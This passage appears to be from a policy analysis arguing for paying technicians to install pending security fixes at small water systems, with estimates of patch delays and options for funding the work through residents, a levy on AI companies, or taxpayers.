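If the technicians installed every waiting fix on each visit, a new fix would wait about 45 days on average instead of 105. In the worked example, the water system would close the flaw about 89 days after its discovery instead of 149. Some fixes would still need the manufacturer or a planned shutdown, and a visit every three months would not help in an emergency. The technicians could also change default passwords and disconnect equipment that nobody needs to reach remotely.

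Warnings and free monitoring do little for operators who have nobody to act on them, which supports paying technicians to do the installation. No trial has tested this yet, so the first technicians should go to randomly chosen systems while the others wait their turn.

Residents of an average small system could cover the $2,000 by paying a few dollars each a year, but the poorest villages would struggle to add it to other repairs. A levy on AI companies would charge the firms whose models increase the number of urgent fixes. Taxpayers also have reason to contribute, because they benefit from safer shared software and hospitals depend on small water systems they do not control. Whoever pays would have to continue after OpenAI's six-month programme ends, since new fixes will keep arriving.
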